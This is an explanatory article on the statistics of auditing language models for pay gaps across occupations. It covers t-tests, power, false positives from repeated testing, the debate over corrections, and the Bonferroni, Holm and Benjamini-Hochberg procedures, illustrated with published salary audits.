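# Testing pay gaps occupation by occupation in audits of language models: multiple comparisons, pooled tests and counts of significant results

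## How a pay audit tests for gaps in many occupations

A pay audit is an experiment in which researchers ask a language model to recommend pay for candidates who are identical except for a demographic cue, such as a first name or a stated gender. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text in reply to a written request (the prompt). Most audits cover several occupations, since a model might recommend equal pay for nurses but unequal pay for surgeons. Many auditors run one statistical test per occupation and report how many occupations showed a gap. Interpreting that count requires understanding how a single test works and what happens when it is run dozens of times.

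### The experiment

The method is older than the models. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, trace it to civil-rights-era investigations of discrimination in hiring and housing, in which investigators presented cases that matched in everything but race or gender. With a language model, the auditor needs only a template. A short one might read:

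> Claire Morgan has applied to our firm in Chicago for a job as a paralegal and meets all the requirements. What annual salary should we offer? Reply with one figure in US dollars.

The auditor records the salary, changes "Claire" to "Daniel" and sends the prompt again. One such pair proves little, because a model's output is partly random and the same prompt can return $68,000 one time and $70,000 the next. Besides gender, a name can suggest age, race or social class. Auditors therefore use many names for each group. Some also send each prompt several times and average the replies to get one salary per name.

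The cue varies from audit to audit. Geiger and colleagues changed the candidate's pronouns, university and degree subject in 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, all since superseded. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) had the user state a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status before asking what salary to request. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) stated the candidate's gender in one study and signalled it through names and pronouns in another. All four models in the second study recommended more for men, by an average of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

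The gap in an occupation is the difference between the mean salaries that the model recommends for the two groups. Auditors express it in dollars, percent or standard deviations, which measure how widely salaries spread around their mean. Standard deviations make occupations easier to compare. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a hiring audit, standardised pay because a chief executive's résumé and an entry-level one lead to very different salary recommendations.

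### The test for one occupation

Suppose an auditor sends the paralegal prompt with 160 male and 160 female names, the same numbers as in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024), an audit of 28 occupations. In this example, the invented salaries average $71,500 for the male names, with a standard deviation of $5,800, and $70,000 for the female names, with a standard deviation of $6,200, so the observed gap is $1,500.

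Even if the model treated men and women alike, two sets of 160 names would almost never have exactly the same mean. The auditor needs to know how large a gap chance alone tends to produce, and the standard error measures this. In Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads, the formula is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of names. Here it gives √(5,800²/160 + 6,200²/160), or about $671.

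The t statistic is the observed gap divided by its standard error, here 1,500/671 ≈ 2.24. The observed gap is a little over twice the size that chance typically produces. For comparison, Born and colleagues report an average gap of $2,408 with a standard error of $159 in their first study, which gives a t statistic of about 15.

The p-value is the probability that an audit like this one would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero (the null hypothesis). For a t statistic of 2.24 with 320 names, the p-value is about 0.026, or 2.6%. The auditor calls a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below a threshold, nearly always 5%, so the paralegal gap is significant.

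The 0.05 threshold is a convention, and a somewhat circular one. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a guide from the American Statistical Association, recounts the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists use it, and scientists use it because colleges taught it to them. The guide also warns against a common misreading of p-values. A p-value of 0.026 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2.6% chance of being true, because the calculation already assumes that it is true.

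The same test is simpler in standard deviations. Both groups have a spread of about $6,000, so the paralegal gap is 0.25 standard deviations, and its standard error is roughly √(1/160 + 1/160) ≈ 0.11. This standard error applies to any occupation with 160 names per group, whatever the job pays. An observed gap has to reach about 0.22 standard deviations, or $1,320 in this example, to be significant.

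Geiger and colleagues rejected the t-test because their salaries did not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and had unequal spreads. They used rank-based tests instead, which check whether one group's salaries tend to be higher than the other's. Welch's t-test allows for unequal spreads, and with 160 names per group it also tolerates moderate departures from the normal distribution. Rank-based tests also produce p-values, so what follows about repeated testing applies to them too.

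### Power, and results that are not significant

A test can also miss a real gap. Its power is the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size, and this depends heavily on how much data the auditor collects. The table gives the power of a t-test at the 5% threshold for three audit sizes, assuming independent observations.

| Observations per group | Standard error (SD) | Smallest significant observed gap (SD) | Power, true gap 0.1 SD | Power, true gap 0.2 SD | Power, true gap 0.3 SD |
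|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 7% | 12% | 21% |
| 160 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 14% | 43% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.028 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Published audits span this whole range. Sorokovikova and colleagues collected 30 replies for each combination of persona, field and seniority. Born and colleagues collected 20,000 replies per model in their second study, or about 10,000 for each gender if the split was even. Their smallest gap was 0.14 standard deviations. A sample that large would almost certainly detect a true gap of that size, but a test with 160 observations per group would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

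A result that is not significant does not show that the model pays the two groups equally. If the measured paralegal gap had been $1,200 instead of $1,500, the p-value would have been about 0.075, above the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true gaps that the same test would not reject, would have run from about −$120 to $2,520. That range includes both zero and a gap of $2,500 a year. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, note that in a small study even large effects can be "drowned in noise".

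Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, coded 599 psychology articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of models that match text for recruitment, avoids this mistake by telling readers to take nonsignificant results in its smaller categories as "underpowered to detect," not "bias-free." An auditor who wants to argue that a gap is absent or negligible needs a different method. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends several, including the equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter.

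Suppose an audit covers 28 occupations, each with 160 names per group and the same true gap of 0.2 standard deviations. Because each test has low power, only about 12 of the 28 gaps would be significant on average. A reader could easily conclude that the model discriminates in some jobs and not in others, even though the true gap is the same in all of them.

### Repeating the test

Now take the opposite case, a model with no gap in any occupation, and let m be the number of occupations tested. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning that it reports a gap where the true gap is zero. The expected number of false positives is the sum of these chances:

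0.05 + 0.05 + … + 0.05 = m × 0.05.

If an auditor tested 28 occupations at the 5% significance level and repeated the whole audit many times on a model with no pay gaps, each audit would find 1.4 "significant" occupations on average, all of them false positives. Occupations with real gaps can't yield false positives, so if 14 of the 28 have real gaps, the expected number of false positives falls to 0.7.

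The chance of at least one false positive takes one more step. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the results of the others, all m of them avoid it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95^m. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.95^m.

This comes to 23% for 5 occupations, 40% for 10, 76% for 28 and 87% for 40.

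The expected number of false positives is 1.4 however the tests are related, because expected values add even when tests are not independent. The 76% chance of at least one false positive comes from the formula 1 − 0.95^m, which does assume independence. If all 28 tests always gave the same result, that chance would be 5%, but whenever one test gave a false positive, all 28 would.

A count of significant results means little unless readers know how many tests were run. Four significant occupations out of five would be strong evidence of a gap in at least one of them, but four out of 80 is what chance would produce on average if there were no gaps. This is one reason Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored. Sorokovikova and colleagues do so for their salary experiment, in which 111 of 400 comparisons were significant. Chance alone would account for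 about 20, so it is very likely that many of the differences are real, but the total does not show which ones.

### Two ways to count errors over a family

To control errors over many tests, an auditor first has to choose a family, the set of tests over which errors are counted together. This choice is partly a matter of judgment. For an audit of one model, the 28 occupations make a natural family. If the auditor adds a second model and treats both sets of results as one family, m rises to 56, the expected number of false positives rises to 2.8, and the chance of at least one rises to 94% if the tests are independent. In a separate experiment on exam questions, Sorokovikova and colleagues kept comparisons by sex, ethnicity and migrant status in separate families because they did not intend to compare across those groups.

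Two error rates are in common use, and both can be defined in the notation of Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. Let R be the number of significant results in the family, which the auditor observes, and let V be the unknown number of those results that are false positives.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family:

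FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

For 28 independent tests with no true gaps, this is the 76% calculated above.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

FDR = E(V/R), with V/R counted as zero when R = 0.

If an audit flags ten occupations and two of them have no true gap, 20% of its flags are false. The false discovery rate is the average of this percentage over many imagined repetitions of the audit, so it describes the procedure, not any single list of occupations.

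When no occupation has a true gap, the two rates are equal, because whenever any results are significant, 100% of them are false. When some gaps are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower and never higher. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed it because one error among many findings often does less harm than one error among few. In one of their examples, which closely resembles a pay audit, researchers compare two treatments in many subgroups of patients and must make a separate recommendation for each.

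### Four approaches to the analysis

Auditors can analyse the same table of salaries in four main ways, and they can combine them. For example, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), which includes a salary audit of models that read images, reports p-values both for each occupation and for all occupations pooled.

- With separate tests, the auditor tests each occupation at the 5% threshold and counts the significant results.
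- With corrected tests, the auditor still tests each occupation but demands stronger evidence from each, so as to limit the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate.
- With a pooled test, the auditor runs a single test of the average gap across all occupations.
- With joint estimation, the auditor fits one statistical model to all the occupations and estimates every gap together, which pulls noisy estimates toward the overall average.

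## Separate tests with a reported count

Separate tests take the least work of the four approaches. The 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues is a clear example of this approach, because they present most of their findings as counts and charts of significant gaps.

### An audit of 28 occupations

Nghiem and colleagues chose 320 first names, 40 for each combination of gender and racial or ethnic group (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). They picked names that strongly suggest one group, such as Heather for White women and Deshawn for Black men. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B what salary to offer each candidate. Both companies have long since replaced these models, so the results are of historical interest.

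The researchers gave each model every name twice in each of 28 occupations, or 17,920 prompts in all, and averaged the two replies. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to 0. At that setting a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the second reply adds little, and almost all the variation that the t-test measures comes from the names.

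GPT-3.5 showed a significant pay gap in 4 of the 28 occupations. It recommended higher pay for women as attorneys, DJs and physicians, and for men as composers. Llama 3 showed a significant gap in 12 occupations and favoured men in all of them except poet. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.4 significant gaps per model, and these should favour men about as often as women. Llama 3's 11-to-1 split is therefore further evidence of a real gap, but it is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the same 320 names appear in every occupation.

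The significant gaps averaged 1.13% of salary for GPT-3.5 and 3.75% for Llama 3. Leaving out the gaps that were not significant makes both averages larger. Nghiem and colleagues also compared the models with US earnings data for 16 occupations. In that comparison they averaged every gap, which gave 0.14% for GPT-3.5 and 0.42% for Llama 3. The real gap between men's and women's earnings in those occupations averages 13%.

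A second experiment added biographies to the prompts. For each occupation, the researchers took 10 biographies of men and 10 of women from an existing collection, had another model remove the names and gendered pronouns, and checked all 560 results by hand. They then combined every biography with every name, producing 716,800 prompts across the two models.

An impressive biography raises the recommended salary whatever name is on it. To allow for this, Nghiem and colleagues replaced the t-test with a mixed model, a regression that gives each biography its own baseline:

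salary = μ + β × F + b + e.

Here μ is the average salary for male names, F is 1 for a female name and 0 for a male one, b is the amount by which a biography raises or lowers pay, and e is the remaining variation. The gap is β, or 100 × β/μ as a percentage. They fitted this model separately in each occupation and again called a gap significant if its p-value was below 0.05.

This time 26 of the 28 occupations had a significant gender gap in at least one model. Women's names received lower salaries in all of them except DJ, model and rapper. Across the 16 occupations with US data, the average gap rose to 0.40% for GPT-3.5 and 1.01% for Llama 3.

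Nghiem and colleagues then used the same kind of regression to compare seven groups with White men. The table gives the number of occupations, out of 28, in which each group received significantly less or more.

| Group compared with White men | GPT-3.5: less | GPT-3.5: more | Llama 3: less | Llama 3: more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 19 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Black men | 1 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Black women | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
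| Hispanic men | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Hispanic women | 11 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Asian men | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Asian women | 13 | 5 | 11 | 3 |

The table covers 7 × 28 = 196 tests per model. GPT-3.5 has 107 significant results and Llama 3 has 119, where chance alone would give about 10, so the models very probably treated some of these groups differently. Small counts are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 recommended significantly lower pay for Black men in one occupation, dietitian, and chance alone could easily produce one significant result in 28 tests.

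Each significant gap also adds one to its column, whatever its size. GPT-3.5 recommended 0.2% less pay (about $130 a year) for Hispanic men than for White men as paralegals, and 8% more (about $6,200) for Hispanic women as rappers.

Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether salaries in each occupation differed at all among the eight race-gender groups when the prompts included no biographies. That brings the salary experiments to 280 tests per model. Nghiem and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests in the paper or its appendix.

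### The argument against correcting

Nghiem and colleagues don't say why they left their tests uncorrected, but other researchers, mostly in epidemiology, have long given reasons for not correcting. The best-known case is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. He argued that a correction guards against the possibility that every null hypothesis in the family is true, so that chance explains everything the researcher sees. He called this the universal null hypothesis and thought it a poor starting point for science, because scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. Corrections also cause researchers to miss real effects, and Rothman wanted scientists to follow up leads even if some turn out to be wrong.

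Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, argued that the case for correction depends on how likely the associations in the data are to be real. Corrections would make sense if researchers were studying random numbers, since every significant result would be a false positive, but they could only do harm if every association were real, since no false positive could occur. He would accept corrections more readily in a study of psychic phenomena than in a study of how drugs affect the body.

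This premise makes a large difference in a pay audit. Suppose 14 of 28 occupations have a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations and the rest have none. With 160 names per group, uncorrected tests will flag about 6.0 real gaps and 0.7 false ones on average, so roughly one flag in ten is wrong. If only 4 occupations have a true gap, the tests will flag about 1.7 real gaps and 1.2 false ones on average, so roughly two flags in five are wrong.

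Pay audits give Rothman some support. All four models in the second study by Born and colleagues recommended higher pay for men, which suggests that real gaps are common. But an auditor can't assume that a new model has a gap, since the purpose of the audit is to find out.

Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, objects that the universal null hypothesis is irrelevant, because two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the chance of a false positive. In the example with 14 real gaps, the other 14 occupations still give a 51% chance of at least one false positive, assuming independent tests. Frane is right, and this removes Rothman's main theoretical objection, but it leaves open the practical question of how many real gaps to expect.

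### Each occupation as its own question

A law firm that asks a model what to pay a paralegal doesn't need to know how the model treats surgeons. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) generalizes this point. In one example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. The claim about biology rests on one test, which had a 5% chance of a false positive if there was no difference, and the tests on chemistry and physics do not change that. A correction is necessary only for the claim that attitudes differ in at least one of the three sciences, because any of the three tests could lead to that claim, which raises its error rate to 14%.

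Goeman (2022), reviewing an earlier article by Rubin, finds this illogical. Under Rubin's rule, an auditor may conclude from an uncorrected test that a model underpays women as paralegals, but not that it underpays women in at least one occupation, although the second claim follows from the first. Goeman thinks a more precise claim should need more evidence, not less. Greenland (2022), who reviewed the same article, sides with Rubin and notes that many specialists in epidemiologic methods have long held the same view.

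The two sides disagree about what the error rate describes. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, considers a researcher who runs 20 tests and reports the only significant one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo counts the search through all 20 tests as part of the procedure, which had up to a 64% chance of producing a significant result to report when no effect existed. Rubin argues that the reported claim concerns one hypothesis and keeps its 5% error rate, although he accepts that hiding the other 19 results can mislead readers in other ways.

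Rubin's view fits the law firm, which chose its occupation before seeing any results, better than it fits a published audit. Readers of an audit usually learn about an occupation because its gap was significant, so they need to know what share of the flagged gaps are real, and a 5% error rate per test does not give that share. More importantly, "12 of 28 occupations" is a statement about the whole family of tests, and an auditor who treats every occupation as a separate question has no reason to add up the results.

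### Dependence on the number of tests

The Bonferroni adjustment, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, considers it absurd that the meaning of a result should depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. He imagines a patient whose blood test is abnormal unless the doctor also ordered a platelet count. The equivalent in a pay audit would be a pay gap for paralegals that stops being significant because the auditor also tested surgeons.

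Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, explain why this seems strange. Researchers use the p-value both to measure how far the data depart from the null hypothesis, which doesn't depend on other tests, and to make decisions with a known error rate, which depends on which decisions they group together. In the paper's example, a team tests ten patient characteristics in a cancer drug study, and the smallest p-value, 0.007, is not significant after correction. If the team shares that one variable with a second group that studies nothing else, the second group can call the same p-value significant.

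So Perneger has a good reason to report the paralegal p-value unchanged, whatever else the auditor tested. But the number of tests matters when the auditor decides whether to call the gap significant and add it to a total. Perneger himself makes an exception for cases where researchers repeat one test in many subgroups with no prior reason to expect the effect to differ between them. He accepts corrections there, and a pay audit is close to such a case.

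### The harm of a missed gap

A false negative in a pay audit lets a biased model pass, and employers may go on using it to underpay people. Perneger makes the same argument for medicine, where a correction might lead researchers to dismiss a treatment that works. Rothman calls it absurd to trade one kind of error for the other without estimating how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

This is a fair objection to automatic correction, but it applies equally to the uncorrected 5% threshold, which auditors also adopt without estimating the consequences of errors. Leaving out the correction also doesn't protect workers very well. With 160 names per group, an uncorrected test misses a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations 57% of the time. Frane recommends larger samples to reduce missed effects. That advice suits audits of language models, where another thousand observations cost far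 less than another thousand patients in a medical study.

He also shows that the argument has become boilerplate, since nine of the papers he lists defend their uncorrected tests with an identical sentence citing Rothman.

### Screening followed by confirmation

The most practical defence of separate, uncorrected tests is that they serve as a screen. Researchers use them to pick out occupations that deserve a closer look, then run a second study to find out which gaps are real. Pawitan and Sjölander describe much of science this way, saying that discoveries remain provisional until someone validates them. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) likewise recommends mild and flexible methods for exploratory work, so that researchers can choose what to pursue after seeing the data.

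Others think uncorrected tests do the most damage in exploratory research. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reject blanket correction and regard Bonferroni as unsuitable for most purposes. But they warn that researchers with many weak leads to choose from can't judge the effect of multiple testing by intuition. In genetics, for example, researchers looked for links between particular genes and diseases until the early 2000s, and few of their findings held up, according to Pawitan and Sjölander. Geneticists now test millions of variants at once and require a p-value below 0.00000005.

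Confirmation works well if auditors do it. In the audit with 14 real gaps of 0.2 standard deviations and 14 occupations without a gap, the auditor screens all 28 occupations with 160 names per group, then retests only the flagged ones with 640 new names per group. A gap counts as confirmed if the retest is significant at 5% in the same direction. The table gives the average results for two screening thresholds, assuming independent observations.

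| Screening threshold | Real gaps flagged | False positives flagged | Real gaps confirmed | False positives confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 0.07 |

The second stage removes nearly all the false positives, but it can't recover a gap that the screen missed. An auditor who intends to confirm the results should therefore screen at a looser threshold than 5%. At 20%, they retest about six more occupations and confirm over three more real gaps.

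The retest needs new names, because at temperature 0 the same prompts would mostly return the same salaries, including most of the false positives. At the GPT-3.5 prices that Nghiem and colleagues paid, the retest after the 20% screen would have cost about a dollar. A shortage of suitable names may limit the retest more than cost does, at least for comparisons by race. Nghiem and colleagues could not find enough names for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women in their main source and had to use a second one.

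Their biography experiment is close to a confirmatory test, although they did not design it as one and it used the same names. When GPT-3.5 saw only a name, it recommended significantly higher pay for women as attorneys, DJs and physicians. These were three of its four original results, and none of the three carried over to the more realistic prompts with biographies. In those, White women received 1.1% less than White men as attorneys and 1.9% less as physicians, and Black women received 2.0% less than White men as DJs. The original results may have been false positives, or the model may respond differently to a name alone.

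### Reporting p-values and reporting a count

Most of these arguments support publishing uncorrected p-values, but few support a headline count of significant results. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, are among the firmest opponents of correction and call concern about multiple comparisons unwarranted. Yet their follow-up, *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* (1998), says that researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests at all. On that view, an auditor should describe the 28 gaps without calling any of them significant, so there would be no count of significant results to report.

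Goeman would consider uncorrected tests only if researchers present all results side by side with equal emphasis. Greenland and Hofman say much the same, and add that the analysis should address one focused question through a few closely related hypotheses. A headline count does not meet the condition of equal emphasis because it includes only significant results. The charts of gender gaps by Nghiem and colleagues do not meet it either, because they leave out every occupation without a significant gap. Their large table of race and gender gaps lists all 28 occupations but leaves a blank wherever a gap was not significant.

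A count of significant results given without the number of tests can also make chance results look like a finding. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* describes a study that made 90 comparisons between male and female animals and found five significant differences, about what chance would produce.

An auditor can respect the valid arguments against correction by publishing every occupation's gap with its standard error and unadjusted p-value. For 28 occupations, this takes less than a page. The law firm can look up the gap for paralegals, a researcher can choose which gaps to retest, and a regulator who wants to limit false positives across all 28 can apply a correction without asking for the data.

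## Correcting the threshold for the number of tests

An auditor who wants fewer false positives can replace the 5% threshold with a stricter one that accounts for the number of tests. The three usual methods require only the list of p-values, so readers can apply them to any audit that publishes it.

To compare the methods, take an invented audit of 28 occupations. Its eight smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0019, 0.0048, 0.0080, 0.012, 0.031 and 0.044, and the other twenty are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would report gaps in eight occupations.

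### Bonferroni

Bonferroni's cutoff for m tests is 0.05/m. With 28 tests, the cutoff is about 0.0018, and two of the eight occupations remain significant. Many papers use an equivalent method, multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and comparing this "adjusted" p-value with 0.05. The third-smallest p-value, 0.0019, becomes 0.053, which is slightly too large to be significant.

The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose m₀ of the m occupations have no true gap. Each of those m₀ tests gives a false positive with probability 0.05/m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

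FWER ≤ m₀ × 0.05/m ≤ 0.05.

This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the guarantee holds even if the same names appear in every occupation. Dependence does affect how far the actual error rate falls below the target. For 28 independent tests with no true gaps, the rate is 4.9%, very close to the target. If all 28 tests always gave the same result, it would be 0.18%, making the correction far stricter than the auditor intended.

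### Holm

The statistician Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979. In his method, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff and flags only the occupations before it.

In the invented audit, the third p-value now has a cutoff of 0.05/26, or 0.00192, and passes. The fourth, 0.0048, exceeds its cutoff of 0.05/25, so Holm's method stops there and flags three occupations.

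Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, again under any dependence. If m₀ of the m occupations have no gap, the occupations flagged before the first false positive all have real gaps, so there are at most m − m₀ of them. At least m₀ tests then remain, and the cutoff at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive can therefore occur only if one of the m₀ occupations without a gap has a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less, and the chance of that is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀ = 0.05.

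Holm's method never flags fewer occupations than Bonferroni, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for deciding which gaps are significant. Bonferroni's one practical advantage is that it easily produces confidence intervals that all hold at once. With 28 occupations and 160 names per group, the auditor reports each gap plus or minus about 3.15 standard errors instead of the uncorrected 1.97.

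### Benjamini-Hochberg

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The auditor again sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and flags the k occupations with the smallest p-values. Because k is the largest such rank, an occupation can be flagged even if its p-value is above its own cutoff, as long as an occupation with a larger p-value meets its cutoff.

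| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0018 | 0.00179 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.00185 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.00192 | 0.0054 |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 | 0.00200 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0018 | 0.00208 | 0.0089 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.0018 | 0.00217 | 0.0107 |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.0018 | 0.00227 | 0.0125 |
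| 8 | 0.044 | 0.0018 | 0.00238 | 0.0143 |
| Occupations flagged | 8 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The formula estimates what share of the significant results could be due to chance. If no occupation had a true gap, about 28 × 0.0080 = 0.22 p-values would fall at or below 0.0080 by chance. Five actually do, so chance accounts for at most about 4.5% of them. At 0.012 the same calculation gives 0.34 out of six, or 5.6%, which is over the limit. At the uncorrected threshold it gives 1.4 out of eight, or 17.5%.

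The 5% applies to the list of flags as a whole, and the last occupation on the list is more likely to be a false positive than the first. Raising the cutoff from 0.0048 to 0.0080 adds one flag and up to 0.09 expected false positives, so that flag has very roughly a 9% chance of being wrong, and a journalist who reports only that occupation can't quote the 5%.

The guarantee also needs more assumptions than Bonferroni's. It holds for independent tests, where the false discovery rate is at most 0.05 × m₀/m, and for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Reusing names makes the gaps in different occupations rise and fall together, which is roughly that kind of dependence, but the proof does not cover two-sided tests in general. A stricter version by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli works under any dependence. For 28 tests it divides every cutoff by 3.93, and in the invented audit it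 flags only one occupation, fewer than Bonferroni. Few auditors use it, because in simulations the ordinary procedure rarely exceeds its limit by much.

### The cost in power

With 160 names per group, the Bonferroni correction for 28 tests raises the smallest significant gap from 0.22 to 0.35 standard deviations, or from $1,320 to about $2,100 in the paralegal example. The table gives the chance of detecting a true gap in one occupation. The Benjamini-Hochberg column assumes that half of the 28 occupations have a gap of that size and the rest have none. Its values are approximate, and all three columns assume independent observations.

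| True gap (SD) | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 61% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 90% | 67% |

When the true gap is 0.3 standard deviations, Bonferroni cuts the power by more than half, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps most of it. At 0.2, both methods detect few of the gaps. Benjamini-Hochberg relaxes its cutoff only when many p-values are small, and weak data produce few small p-values.

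Bonferroni also distorts the sizes of the gaps it flags. If the true gap is 0.3 and an observed gap must reach 0.35 to count, every flagged gap is an overestimate.

More data solves both problems. About 330 names per group, roughly twice as many, would restore the 76% power under Bonferroni.

### Corrections in published audits

Geiger and colleagues used a stricter correction than they needed. Their prompts described a graduate about to join Google as a programme manager, and asked for an opening salary offer in the voice of either the new hire or the employer. The prompts referred to the graduate as "he", "she" or "they", or used no pronoun. These four conditions make six pairs, which gives 48 comparisons across two voices and four models. After correction, 30 of the 48 (62.5%) were significant.

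The researchers multiplied each p-value by 48, which is the ordinary Bonferroni correction. They also lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/100 because they ran other tests in the paper. Either step alone would have been reasonable, the first for the pronoun tests and the second for the whole paper. Together, the two steps required an uncorrected p-value below about 0.00001, as if the researchers had run 4,800 tests.

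Their corrected threshold reduced their statistical power only slightly, because they had 12,350 prompts for each pronoun in each voice and model, but it changed one of their conclusions. They report that no model distinguished significantly between "he" and "she" when the employer asked. Yet GPT-4o recommended $551 more for "she", with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.00013, which would have been significant after correcting for 48 tests or for 100.

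The closest thing to an occupation in this audit is the graduate's degree subject. Geiger and colleagues charted the median salaries for each pronoun in all 19 subject conditions but ran no tests on them, citing the multiple comparisons problem, which was probably too cautious. Comparing "he" with "she" in every subject, voice and model takes 152 tests, each with 650 replies per pronoun. If the replies are independent, a Bonferroni-corrected test would still detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time, slightly more often than an uncorrected test with 160 names.

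Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, measured bias as the share of t-tests that remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They had six models summarise résumés, changed the candidate's name and other demographic cues, and compared the summaries on features such as reading ease and positive tone. Changing race produced significant differences in up to 17% of tests on average, for Mixtral 8x7B, and changing gender did so in almost none.

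The correction makes low scores easier to interpret, because a model with no bias would almost always score 0% instead of about 5%. The share still doesn't measure how large the differences are, because it depends on the sample size. The same paper shows this with another measure based on significance tests, which checks whether the top-ranked résumés for a job come evenly from four demographic groups. Seshadri and colleagues found an imbalance in 3.66% of tests when they tested each job advert separately, and in 30.68% when they combined the adverts for each occupation. They attribute the increase mainly to the sensitivity of the measure, since the larger samples made the same imbalances easier to detect.

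Some audits have far larger families of tests. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models credit people's successes to ability and effort or to luck and easy tasks. It covered 27 nationalities, races and religions, each with male and female names, in ten settings, for both success and failure. That gives up to 1,080 combinations to test for each model, and 54 of them could be significant by chance alone. The Bonferroni cutoff would be a p-value below 0.00005. The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff would depend on the results, and would be about 0.014 if 300 combinations passed. The choice between the two methods therefore matters much more here than with 28 occupations.

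### Procedures for flagging subgroups

Statisticians have also designed procedures for fairness audits, most of them for models that classify people. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use "flagging" a group to mean declaring that the model treats it worse by more than the auditor considers negligible, and "certifying" a group to mean declaring that the model's performance for it is acceptable. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they limit the family-wise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags.

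To flag groups, they first estimate how precisely each disparity is measured, using the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates the disparity in each. They then compute a p-value for every group from these results and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They prove that the procedure works in large samples if the groups don't overlap or if the outcome is binary, such as right or wrong. The second condition is useful because groups often overlap. Black women, for example, also belong to the groups "Black people" and "women".

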